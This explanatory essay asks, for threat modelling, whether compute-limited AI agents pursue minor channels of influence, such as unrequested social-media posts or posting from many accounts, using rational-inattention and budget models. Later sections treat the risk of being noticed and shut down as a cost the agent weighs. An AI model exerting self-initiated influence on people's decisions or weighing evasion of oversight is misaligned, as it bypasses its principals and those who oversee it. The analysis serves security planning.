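# Do AI agents with limited compute bother with minor channels of influence?

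## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. It might search the web, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next action. Many goals depend on what other people decide, and an agent may have several ways of influencing them. A few matter a great deal, but most matter very little. Would an agent with limited computing power bother with the minor ones? The answer matters to security planners because some threat models (descriptions of what an adversary wants, can do and will try) assume that an AI will try everything.

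An agent that wants an organization to adopt a proposal can write the report that the decision-makers will read before they vote. It can also post about the proposal on a social network, where a decision-maker, or a friend of one, might see it. A channel is a way of influencing an outcome, and it is minor if its expected payoff is small compared with that of the agent's best available option. Here the report is the main channel and the post is a minor one. "Wants" means that the agent's actions tend towards adoption in a range of circumstances, and implies nothing about feelings.

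Both channels draw on the same token budget. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Each one takes computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much computation an agent has used. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, as opposed to when it is trained. In many recent models, much of it goes to reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Deliberating about a post therefore uses up the budget just as writing the post does. A bounded agent pursues its goals with a limited supply of computation, time or money, as every real agent does.

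### Choosing when thought is free, and when it is not

The standard theory of rational choice starts from a chooser without limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this figure as someone with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which option is best. For each action *a*, the chooser takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies its value *u(o)* by its probability given the action, and adds up the products:

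EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The total is the action's expected utility, and the rational choice is the action with the highest total. Suppose adoption of the proposal has utility 1 and rejection has utility 0, so that expected utility equals the probability of adoption. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that spending the whole budget on the report gives a 60% chance of adoption, and that a post takes 500 tokens and adds 0.1 percentage points. If the last 500 tokens of work on the report add 0.3 points, the agent does better by skipping the post. If they add only 0.05, because the report is already about as good as it will get, the agent gains 0.05 points by moving those tokens to the post.

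But estimating these numbers takes tokens too. Suppose checking who reads the network takes 1,000 tokens. Using those tokens on the report would add at least 0.1 points, which is twice what the agent could gain by switching to the post. So checking isn't worthwhile, and the agent has to act on its first guess, which could be to post. Scarce compute therefore rules out weighing small options carefully, but whether the agent also drops those options depends on what it does when it doesn't weigh them.

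The statistician Leonard Savage raised the same difficulty in the 1960s, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to obey the theory strictly, even when computing it costs more than the prize.

The economist Herbert Simon had already built a theory around limits of this kind, which he named bounded rationality. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* separates all the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. The agent takes the first alternative in the smaller set that meets its aspiration level, the minimum it counts as good enough, instead of looking for the best one. Someone selling a house might set that minimum at $15,000 and accept the first offer above it. Simon called this satisficing. He tried the idea on two chess positions, looking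 ahead eight moves by each player. The rules allow roughly 10²⁴ lines of play over those moves, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he searched for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

A satisficing agent stops once its report is good enough, and may never get to the post even if it has tokens to spare. That could change if the decision-makers send the report back, because Simon expected the set of options considered to grow when satisfactory ones are hard to find and to shrink when they are easy to find. So an agent that ignores social media while its main channel works may turn to it after a setback. It could also lower its aspiration level, which Simon thought less persistent agents would do.

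An agent that splits tokens between a report and a post can't easily shift them to whichever returns more, because it lacks a good measure of the returns. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes much the same problem. In the 1930s Simon studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, but they fought over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The solution in Simon's textbooks was to balance the return on the last dollar spent on one against the return on the last dollar spent on the other. The managers couldn't do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar bought in either use.

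Resource rationality, a later development of Simon's idea, puts the cost of thinking into the sum. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, compare procedures for reaching a decision instead of comparing actions. The best procedure *h* is the one that maximizes

E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of running *h*]

A resource-rational agent takes into account that time and processing used on this decision are no longer available for later ones. Satisficing can be resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths point to a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the optimal strategy for certain problems in which getting information uses up resources. But a satisficer and a resource-rational agent still act differently when each has finished a report and has a few thousand tokens left with no other use. The satisficer stops, while the resource-rational agent goes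 on to the post if it expects the post to do any good on balance.

An agent cannot repeat this calculation for every choice, because working out how much to think also takes thinking. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have mostly solved this problem for people in advance, leaving them with a set of simple rules. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian applied a related idea to machines, with a standard for an agent's program called bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if no other program that the same hardware could run would do better. An agent whose training left it with no habit of thinking about social networks could therefore miss a useful post and still be running the best program available to it.

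Language models already show some of this economy. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles in which two variables out of a list of 3 to 16 determined an outcome. On short lists the models mostly checked one pair after another. On longer lists they shifted towards eliminating many pairs at once, except where the logic of the puzzle made elimination inefficient. The researchers take this as evidence that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation. The statistical fit was loose, however. The models were also choosing how to solve a problem they had been given, so the study doesn't show whether a model would look for extra channels of influence. AI safety proposals have also drawn on resource rationality, but according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026),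 they did so because AI systems must serve humans with limited cognitive abilities. Applying the idea to the AI's own limits is less familiar.

### Why an agent might not post

Suppose the agent hands in its report and never posts. It may never have considered posting, because nothing in the process that produced its actions brought the option up. It may have considered posting and decided against it, because the tokens were more useful in the report or because posting carried some risk. Or it may have no goal that posting would serve. An agent whose only goal is a well-written report has achieved that goal once the report is well written, even if the vote goes against the proposal.

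All three agents leave the same record, an empty account, but they would start posting under different conditions. The agent that overlooked the option might post if it were more capable or if its instructions mentioned the network in passing. The agent that declined because of the cost would post once tokens became cheap enough. Neither change would make the agent that lacks the goal post. People need forecasts when conditions change, and a forecast that assumes the wrong reason for an agent's silence will fail then.

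Economists face this problem when they study shoppers. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. If the item they would have liked most is on page two, an observer would be wrong to infer from their choice that they liked it less.

They also found a partial solution, which assumes that removing an option someone never noticed doesn't change which other options the person notices. Under this assumption, if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person must have noticed that option. In the example, an agent that can write the report, email a director or post on the social network might choose the email. If a researcher then cuts off its access to the network and the agent writes the report instead, it must have considered posting. But if the agent sends the email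 either way, the test doesn't show whether it overlooked the network or considered posting and rejected it.

Researchers can often read an AI agent's reasoning tokens as well as observe its actions. If the agent considers a post in its reasoning and rejects it, that is good evidence that the option came up. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence that the option didn't come up, since a model doesn't necessarily write out everything that shapes its output.

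Goals are harder to identify than attention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the position that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to these agents. Its experiments combine observations of an agent navigating a simple grid with probes of the model's internal representations. The results support the view that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's goals.

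Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to explain why it left something undone. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. The models could repeat measurements as often as they liked, and the instructions told them that this would help. The researchers first tested how well each model estimated heights as a separate task, then scored its tower on a scale where 0 meant random choice and 1 meant full use of the skill it had shown. Most models fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements. The study used models available in early 2025, and current ones may be more thorough. Still, these models often did too little of something useful, even though it was well within their abilities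 and served the goal they had been given. If an agent doesn't post on social media, it would therefore be rash to infer that posting had nothing to offer.

### Influence on instruction and influence without it

Assigned influence is influence that a person instructed the AI to exert, for example by telling the agent to promote the proposal on social media. If the person asks only for a report and the agent also starts posting, that is self-initiated influence, which the AI attempts without being told to.

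Much of the experimental work on AI persuasion concerns assigned influence, including some that at first appears to concern influence a model chooses to exert. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, on topics in public policy, finance and health. A control group read information cards, and the other participants discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but did not direct it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive. The comparison helps show which methods a model picks when nobody prescribes them. But the researchers supplied the goal in both conditions, so the model did not decide for itself that the participant's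 opinion needed changing.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) comes closer to the self-initiated kind. It audited five language models in everyday conversations where users wanted information or advice. Virtually all of the conversations contained persuasive techniques, mostly appeals to logic or numbers, though no one had asked for persuasion. But these techniques appeared in replies the models had to write anyway, so they required no new channel, unlike opening an account to post about a proposal. A persuasive style also does not show that the model was pursuing an outcome beyond the conversation.

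How an agent behaves when told to influence people is therefore weak evidence of whether it would try to do so on its own. An instruction to post gives the agent a goal and points out the channel, which removes two of the three possible reasons for silence. We can then observe only whether the agent complies and how well it performs. Silence without an instruction is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with one, since an agent that has never posted on its own may post a thousand times a day when told to.

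Counting attempts doesn't measure influence either. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Two predictions

Neglect is the prediction that a bounded agent leaves most minor channels alone. It has support from Simon's work and from rational inattention, the theory of agents that choose what to learn by weighing the value of information against the attention needed to process it. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, notes that such agents usually consider only a few actions and sometimes just one. Exploitation is the opposite prediction, that a capable agent will use the minor channels too. It assumes exhaustive optimization, meaning that the agent finds and uses every opening that gives it any net gain.

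If the agent neglected minor channels, the data would show its report and no activity in most of the small channels, and its reasoning would seldom mention them. A slight rise in the value of a post would usually change nothing, though a large rise might, and so might the failure of the report. If the agent exploited minor channels, the data would show the report followed by many smaller actions, such as a post, a comment under someone else's post, and a note to a junior member of staff. Small changes in the compute a channel takes, or in its value, would change the agent's mix of activities.

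The number of posts helps distinguish neglect from exploitation only when a post would bring a small net gain and the agent has been given a goal without being told which channels to use. If a post would achieve nothing or backfire, both predictions are that the agent won't post. An agent may also post often because of an instruction or a habit from training, so a high number of posts does not establish exploitation. Even under the right conditions, it takes many runs to distinguish an agent that never posts from one that posts once in fifty runs and so has not ignored the network.

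## What rational inattention theory predicts

The economist Christopher Sims began developing rational inattention theory in 1998 to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to public news. In his models, people can get the information, but processing it takes effort. An AI agent with web access is in a similar position, since every page it reads uses tokens. Sims's framework lets us calculate which channels such an agent would look into and which it would ignore.

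### From prior belief to action

An agent in the model starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each state of the world that bears on its choice. The agent promoting a proposal, for example, might assign a probability to the decision-makers reading the social network. The agent then chooses what to find out and how precisely. It might look up whether the chair has an account, sample a hundred posts, or learn nothing. Its research produces a signal, which it uses to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Then it takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated belief.

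When it chooses what to find out, the agent already takes this last step into account. Maćkowiak and colleagues write its problem as maximizing

E[*U*(*y*, *x*)] − λ × *I*(*y*; *x*)

Here *x* is the state, *y* is the action, and *U*(*y*, *x*) is the utility of that action in that state. The attention cost λ is the utility the agent gives up for each unit of information it processes, and the mutual information *I*(*y*; *x*) is the number of units.

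The definition of mutual information uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If state *k* has probability *p*ₖ, the entropy of the belief is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

An agent that is certain has zero entropy. With natural logarithms, two equally likely states give an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 5% and 95% give only 0.20, because the agent is already fairly sure. Mutual information is the entropy of the prior belief minus the average entropy left after the signal. A signal that settles a fifty-fifty question carries 0.69 units, and one that leaves the agent 90% sure carries 0.37. Going from 50% to 90% confidence takes only slightly more information than going from 90% to certainty.

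The formula measures the information that the agent's action carries about the state, rather than everything the agent could have learned. This works because an agent gains nothing by using compute to distinguish two signals that lead to the same action. If the agent would just write the report no matter what it found on the network, it won't look at the network.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), interpret the effort of acquiring information in terms of yes-or-no questions. If each question takes the same effort and the agent chooses its questions as efficiently as possible, the expected number of questions, and so the expected effort, is proportional to the mutual information. For example, an agent needs two questions to find out which of four equally likely situations holds, and one question if there are only two. Its initial belief has twice as much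 entropy in the first case.

### How prior beliefs enter the choice

Matějka and McKay solved the problem for an agent choosing from a finite list of options. If the true payoffs are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the agent chooses option *i* with probability

P(*i* | *v*) = *w*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ)

where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that the agent ends up choosing option *i*, averaged over all the states it thinks possible. With equal weights this is the multinomial logit, a standard formula in economics for choices among several alternatives. The choice is random because the agent doesn't find out everything, so it sometimes makes mistakes. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. As λ approaches zero the agent always picks the best option, and when λ is very high it picks whatever looked best before it started.

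Prior beliefs affect the choice only through the weights. Suppose λ is 1, and posting on the network is in fact worth 2 more than another round of work on the report. With equal weights, the agent posts with 88% probability. If the weight on posting is 10%, the probability falls to 45%. If the weight is zero, the agent never posts, however much a post would achieve, because it never does the research that would reveal this. The prior belief and λ determine the weights. There is no general closed-form formula for them, but a computer can usually find them easily.

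A modest difference in first impressions can have a large effect on the weights. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer choosing between a known alternative and a job applicant who is either half a unit better or half a unit worse. If the employer expects the applicant to be 0.2 better on average, it treats them as if they were 0.1 better than they are. If it expects 0.35, it treats them as if they were 0.5 better than they are. At about 0.4 it hires without looking, and at an expected shortfall of the same size it rejects without looking. In the same way, an agent could stop paying attention to a channel with a slightly poor reputation well before that reputation alone would rule the channel out.

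### How much attention a minor channel gets

Often the question is how much to do, such as how many posts to write this week. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat a case of this kind in which a manager sets a price, and the same mathematics applies to an agent that adjusts its posting to conditions on the network. The agent loses utility when its action *y* misses the ideal level *ax*:

*U*(*y*, *x*) = −*r*(*ax* − *y*)²

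Here *x* is the condition that matters, for instance how much the decision-makers are discussing the proposal online. The number *a* is how far the ideal amount of posting moves when *x* moves by one unit, and *r* is how much a miss of a given size costs. The agent's prior belief about *x* is a normal distribution with variance σ², which measures how unpredictable the condition is. The best level of attention is then

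ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2*ra*²σ²))

Attention, ξ, is the share of the variance that the agent removes by observing the condition. It ranges from 0, when the agent ignores the condition, to nearly 1, when it follows the condition almost exactly.

The product *ra*²σ² is the loss the agent should expect if it ignores a channel. If this loss is 10 for the main channel and 0.4 for the minor one, then at λ = 1 attention to the main channel is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The same calculation for the minor channel gives 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25, which the formula replaces with 0.

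| Channel | Expected loss if ignored | Attention at λ = 1 | Attention at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Minor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.875 |

Cutting λ, the penalty on attention, from 1 to 0.1 hardly changes how the agent treats the main channel, but it raises attention to the minor channel from 0 to 0.875. The formula implies that whenever the agent attends to a condition, it reduces the expected loss to λ/2 and stops there, because the penalty for reducing it further would exceed the benefit. At λ = 1, the agent therefore reduces the main channel's loss from 10 to 0.5 but ignores the minor channel, whose loss is already below 0.5, at 0.4. The agent starts attending to the minor channel when λ falls below 0.8, and its attention reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.4.

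The theory predicts that the agent will neglect the minor channel while λ is above this threshold. In that range, a slightly lower λ or a slightly more valuable channel has no effect, but once λ is below the threshold, the agent responds to both changes. An observer who watched the agent for a year while λ fell from 5 to 1 would see no interest in the minor channel and might wrongly conclude that the agent would never become interested.

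The calculation treats the two channels as separate, which is right when each unit of information reduces the agent's payoff by a fixed amount. Sims's 2003 model instead limits the total amount of information the agent can process. There, λ is the value of the last unit of capacity, so a demanding main channel means the agent gives up more by attending to anything else.

An agent that pays no attention to the network may still post on it. When ξ is 0, the agent does whatever is best given its prior belief, which could be posting once a day. A program that posts at the same rate whatever happens on the network is ignoring the network in the sense of this formula. The theory predicts silence only if we also assume that an agent that hasn't looked would not post.

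### When an agent ignores an option altogether

When the agent chooses among separate options, the threshold takes a different form. The options that it chooses with positive probability make up its consideration set, and it ignores the rest. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, showed that a rationally inattentive agent forms such sets, and worked out the conditions that determine what is in them. The agent can ignore option *i* if

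E[ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ) ] ≤ 1

where the average runs over the agent's prior belief. Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2020), in *Rational Inattention via Ignorance Equivalence*, describe the condition as a market entry test for a new option. If the agent currently does nothing but its main task, the test value is just the average of exp(*d*/λ), where *d* is how much more the new option pays than the main task. The option enters the consideration set if this value is above 1.

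Take a channel that pays 3 more than the main task with probability 0.05 and 1 less otherwise. Its expected payoff relative to the main task is 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.80, so an agent that had to decide without looking would leave it alone. At λ = 1 the test value is

0.05 × exp(3) + 0.95 × exp(−1) ≈ 1.00 + 0.35 = 1.35

and the agent considers the channel. At λ = 2 it is

0.05 × exp(1.5) + 0.95 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.22 + 0.58 = 0.80

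and the agent ignores it. The expected payoff is negative both times. Solving the choice rule for this channel shows how the agent behaves at each price:

| Attention cost λ | Test value | Chance of use when the channel pays | Chance of use when it doesn't | Chance of use overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.3 | 96% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 38% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channel is worth considering because the agent can check first and use it only when it looks likely to help. The agent then gets much of the gain of 3 and seldom suffers the loss of 1. At λ = 1, using the channel adds 0.046 to the agent's average payoff and the attention required subtracts 0.042, so the channel is only just worth using. The agent stops using it entirely once λ rises above about 1.22.

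The average payoff of a minor channel is a poor guide to whether an agent will consider it. Suppose one post usually does nothing but occasionally reaches the one person whose vote is in doubt, while another reliably achieves slightly less than the same effort spent on the report. The agent is more likely to consider the first post. It won't consider the second, however little compute that would take, because it has nothing to learn about that post.

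In the example, an agent that can't investigate the channel would use it only if it thought the chance of success was above 25%. Being able to investigate lowers that threshold to about 10% at λ = 2 and about 3% at λ = 1. If the chance is really 5% but an agent at λ = 1 believes it is 2%, the agent won't investigate, so it won't find the evidence that would correct its belief. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't require accurate priors, but that a mistaken prior can do more harm than in other models because it also distorts what the agent investigates. Some minor channels could stay unused for a long time only because the agent's prior was wrong.

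Armenter and colleagues prove that an agent's consideration set never needs more options than there are states. An agent that distinguishes only two states, "the decision-makers read the network" and "they don't", can do as well as possible by considering two options, even if a thousand are available. This limit barely constrains an agent whose prior covers millions of situations. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, extended the test to continuous choices, such as exactly when to post.

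An agent can't always judge options one at a time, because an ignored option may become attractive when another is added. Matějka and McKay demonstrate this with a safe option that yields 1/2 and a risky one that yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If state 2 is unlikely enough, the agent takes the safe option without checking the state. They then add an option that yields a large gain in state 1 and an equally large loss in state 2. This makes it worthwhile to find out the state, and if it turns out to be state 2, the agent has reason to take the risky option it used to ignore. Similarly, an agent that starts reading the social network to learn which objections its report should answer could discover from the same reading that a post would help.

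### Why a thousand accounts can count as one

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to the ordinary logit formula. Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. A blue bus then starts to run, identical except for its colour. The ordinary formula gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the train's share falls even though the new bus offers nothing new. Matějka and McKay proved that their agent treats two options as one if it knows in advance that they always have the same value. The train therefore keeps its half, and the buses share the other half.

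The same result applies to social network accounts. If an agent can post from any of a thousand accounts and knows that a post would have the same effect from each, it is no more likely to post than if it had one account. The number of channels available to an agent is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to use any of them.

In the model, the agent chooses a single option, but an agent with a thousand accounts could post from all of them. If the effects add up, posting from all of them is a new option with a larger payoff. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by that number. Suppose there are two channels like the one the agent ignored at λ = 2, which succeed or fail together, and the agent can use both in place of two equal portions of its main task. This doubles the payoffs, which is equivalent to halving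 λ to 1, so the test value rises to 1.35 and the agent considers the pair. The agent needs to find out only once whether the posts would work, and it can use the answer for both channels.

This assumes the second post achieves as much as the first, which it won't if both accounts have the same followers. It also leaves out the tokens needed to write each post and the greater risk of detection. So near-identical posts can amount to one small option or one large one, depending on whether their effects add up.

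Similar options that are not exact duplicates fall in between. Matějka and McKay compare a train that always yields 1/2 with two buses that are each equally likely to yield 1 or 0. If the buses are always fast or slow together, the agent chooses a bus half the time. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, the agent uses its attention to find out which is fast, and never takes the train. Each bus has the same expected payoff in both cases. A spread of channels whose prospects differ, such as a trade forum, a local paper and a director's former colleague, should therefore attract more attention than the same number of accounts that reach a single audience.

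### What people do in the laboratory

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports four experiments that tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and were paid according to whether their choice suited the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time. A very small number of people did, and the rest avoided at least some of the effort.

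The experiment closest to the question of minor channels varied the stakes. Each of 52 people judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, with both equally likely, 50 times at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points of chance to win $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of participants, the choices did not significantly violate two basic requirements: using the information they had sensibly, and not becoming less accurate as rewards rose. Some people were close to guessing at every reward level, while others were nearly perfect even for 5 points, so the effort that attention takes differs a great deal from person to person.

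The entropy cost predicts the size of the change poorly. Under that cost, the log-odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. Someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should almost never be wrong for 95, and someone who is right 75% of the time for 95 points should be right only about 51% of the time for 5. The 67% and 75% are averages over all participants, which can mislead when people differ so much, but the pattern also appears in individual participants. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, Dean and Neligh found 66 in which accuracy responded to the reward significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and 8 in which it responded faster.

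With λ estimated from how carefully people handled the large rewards, the theory would predict almost complete neglect of the small ones, but people didn't neglect them. This result may not apply to how an agent with a token budget treats minor channels. Participants had to stay in the laboratory until everyone had finished, so hurrying through the small rewards didn't let them leave early or spend more time on the large ones.

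Another experiment tested whether people stop looking altogether when the theory implies that they should. The 54 participants chose between option a, which paid $10 in state 1, and option b, which paid $10 in state 2. Dean and Neligh first made the two states equally likely and measured how often each person's choices of a were right. They then raised the probability of state 1 to 60%, 75% and 85%. According to the theory, a person whose choices of a had been right 70% of the time should stop looking and always choose a when state 1 is 75% likely. Among the people who should have stopped choosing b, 35%, 27% and 29% did so at the three levels. Among those who should have kept choosing it, 0%, 7% and 13% stopped. The differences are in the predicted direction, and the first two are statistically significant. But around two thirds of the people who should never have chosen b still chose it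 at least once in 50 rounds.

The evidence is stronger for the idea that adding an option can lead people to choose one they had ignored. Dean and Neligh offered 28 participants a choice between a safe 50 points and an option b that paid slightly more than 50 in state 2 and clearly less in state 1. In state 2, people chose b 28.3% of the time. When the researchers added an option that paid 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, that share rose to 55.6%. The new option gave people a reason to find out the state, which made them more likely to choose b when it paid more than the safe option. Theories in which people simply have random tastes, or a fixed ability to perceive the state, cannot produce this result.

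A fourth experiment exposed a different weakness of the entropy cost, under which telling 49 balls from 51 is no harder than telling 10 from 90. The entropy cost implies that people do equally well in every case with the same payoffs. This was false for 23 people who judged whether a screen had more or fewer than about 50 red balls, but roughly true for 24 people who had to find the most frequent letter in a grid and decide whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Deciding whether a post is worth writing is more like judging the number of balls, because it takes a lot of data to tell a post that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of adoption from one that adds nothing. The entropy cost therefore probably understates the effort needed to evaluate a minor channel, which would make neglect more likely, whereas people's slow response to stakes makes it less likely.

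*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three sets of experiments, including the one with 49 and 51 balls, to test whether people have a fixed amount of attention, as in Sims's 2003 model, or more of it when more is at stake. If capacity were fixed, people would have been as accurate as they could be even for 5 points. But they earned an average of 3.34 points in the 5-point rounds, when the accuracy they achieved at 40 points would have earned them 3.55. Fixed capacity also failed to explain the results for recognizing shapes and counting balls. When people judged the size of an angle, however, higher rewards did not clearly make them more accurate, possibly because extra effort doesn't help much with that task.

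Field evidence supports the prediction that attention follows incentives. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a study of professional forecasters in Brazil, who could revise their inflation forecasts on any day. On the day of a monthly forecasting contest, both the share who updated and their accuracy rose sharply.

### How well the theory fits an AI agent

As with resource rationality, an agent can't repeat the rational inattention calculation for every choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues call the theory an "as-if" model, meaning it describes behaviour without describing the thinking behind it. They expect it to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly with plenty of information available. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows where to look on each one. A driver also knows where to look for road signs, but is unlikely to pick out exactly the right information when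 the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

For an AI system, most of the repetition happens in training. Caplin, Martin and colleagues report one suggestive case, a machine-learning system trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Like most of the human data, its predictions were consistent with costly learning that responds to incentives and inconsistent with a fixed capacity. But reading X-rays is a narrow task with many examples. An agent trained mainly on writing code may be much better at judging which files to open than whether a social network is worth checking. The theory is therefore more likely to hold for the first choice than for the second, and whether language models follow it at all needs to be tested on the models themselves.

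The model also assumes that the agent knows its options. In Matějka and McKay's version, the agent is aware of every action and uncertain only about the payoffs. The theory therefore covers an agent that decided a channel wasn't worth looking into, but not one that never noticed it.

The theory measures attention by mutual information, which depends only on how much the agent's uncertainty falls, not on how many tokens it reads. Suppose an agent can learn whether the chair uses the network from either a 20,000-token thread or a 50-token profile page. It gains the same information from both, at most 0.69 units. The theory treats the two as requiring equal attention because it assumes that information is available in whatever form suits the agent best. Good search tools make that assumption more realistic for an AI agent.

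Sometimes no search tool can help. Sims's example is a prospector who has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil underground. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that a model with a fixed cost of observation suits such cases better. If an agent can learn whether posts influence the directors only by posting and watching what happens, it can't find out first and stay silent when the answer is no. Some of its early posts would then be tests. An observer could mistake them for a sign that the agent uses every available channel, when it is still deciding whether to use this one.

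Finally, λ covers only the effort of getting information, and the model has no separate term for the effort of acting. Even at λ = 0, when the agent knows every option's payoff and picks the best, it skips a post that would take more tokens to write than the result is worth. The payoffs therefore have to include the effort of acting and the expected loss if someone notices and shuts the agent down. In the channel that yields 3 more or 1 less, subtracting another 0.5 for effort and risk changes the payoffs to 2.5 and −1.5. The test value at λ = 1 then falls from 1.35 to 0.82, and the agent ignores the channel even though λ hasn't changed.

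## How budgets, copies and the risk of exposure change the prediction

We can separate the resources an agent uses for acting from those it uses for attention by assuming it already knows what each channel returns and only has to divide its budget among them.

### The return a minor channel has to beat

Most channels have diminishing returns. The first few thousand tokens of work on a report decide whether its argument makes sense, and the last few thousand tidy the footnotes. Write *R*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) for the payoff from spending *x*ᵢ units of budget on channel *i*. The exposure cost *e*ᵢ is the loss the agent should expect, per unit spent there, from someone noticing it, blocking it or shutting it down. With a total budget of *B*, the agent maximizes

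Σ [*R*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *e*ᵢ*x*ᵢ], where Σ *x*ᵢ ≤ *B*

If the next unit spent on one channel would bring more, after exposure cost, than the last unit spent on another, the agent gains by moving a unit across. It has the best split when no such move helps, which means that the last unit brings the same net return in every channel it uses. This common return is the shadow price μ, the value of one more unit of budget in its best use. An unused channel deserves its first unit only if

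*R*ᵢ′(0) > μ + *e*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ′(0) is the return per unit at the very start of spending. The textbook answer to Milwaukee's playground problem was the same rule, with two uses of money and no exposure cost. The channel's total payoff doesn't appear in the condition. A channel could be worth very little altogether and still deserve its first unit, provided that unit goes a long way.

Suppose that putting *x* units into a channel has a payoff of *a* ln(1 + *x*/*k*), so the next unit returns *a*/(*k* + *x*). The number *a* sets the scale, and *k* is the number of units after which the next unit returns half as much as the first did. Let the main channel have *a* = 100 and *k* = 10, so that its first unit returns 10. Let the minor channel have *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, so that its first unit returns 2. Leaving exposure aside for now, the agent should put everything into the main channel until the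 return there falls to 2, which happens at 40 units.

| Budget | Spent on main channel | Spent on minor channel | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 990.5 | 9.5 | 0.10 |

As with the attention threshold, an agent's behavior below this threshold doesn't show how close it is to crossing it. Agents with 5 and 39 units both ignore the minor channel. Past 40 units the agent uses it, but the channel's share stays below 1% however large the budget grows.

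The gain is also small. At a budget of 100, using the minor channel raises the total payoff from 239.8 to 240.0, or about 0.1 per cent. An agent that got this decision wrong would lose almost nothing, so training that rewards results would barely correct it. We should expect real agents near the threshold to make both kinds of mistake, sometimes using a minor channel that isn't worth it and sometimes ignoring one that is.

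The threshold also depends on the logarithm, under which extra budget for the main channel always adds some value. Real channels often reach a point where it adds none. Once the directors have the report, for example, further work on it is worth nothing, and the shadow price drops at once to the return on the next best channel. An agent with tokens left at that point may post even if its whole budget was only 20.

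### When being noticed costs something

Now suppose that each unit spent on posting carries a 1% chance of a loss of 200, perhaps because a moderator traces the account and the directors throw out the report along with the posts. The expected loss from exposure is 0.01 × 200 = 2 per unit, which equals the return on the first unit of posting and exceeds the return on later units. No budget makes the minor channel worthwhile, because a larger budget lowers only the shadow price, and even at a shadow price of zero the first unit would bring no net gain.

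Smaller risks raise the threshold instead of abolishing it:

| Chance per unit of losing 200 | Exposure cost | Budget at which the agent starts to post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 90 |
| 0.75% | 1.5 | 190 |
| 0.95% | 1.9 | 990 |
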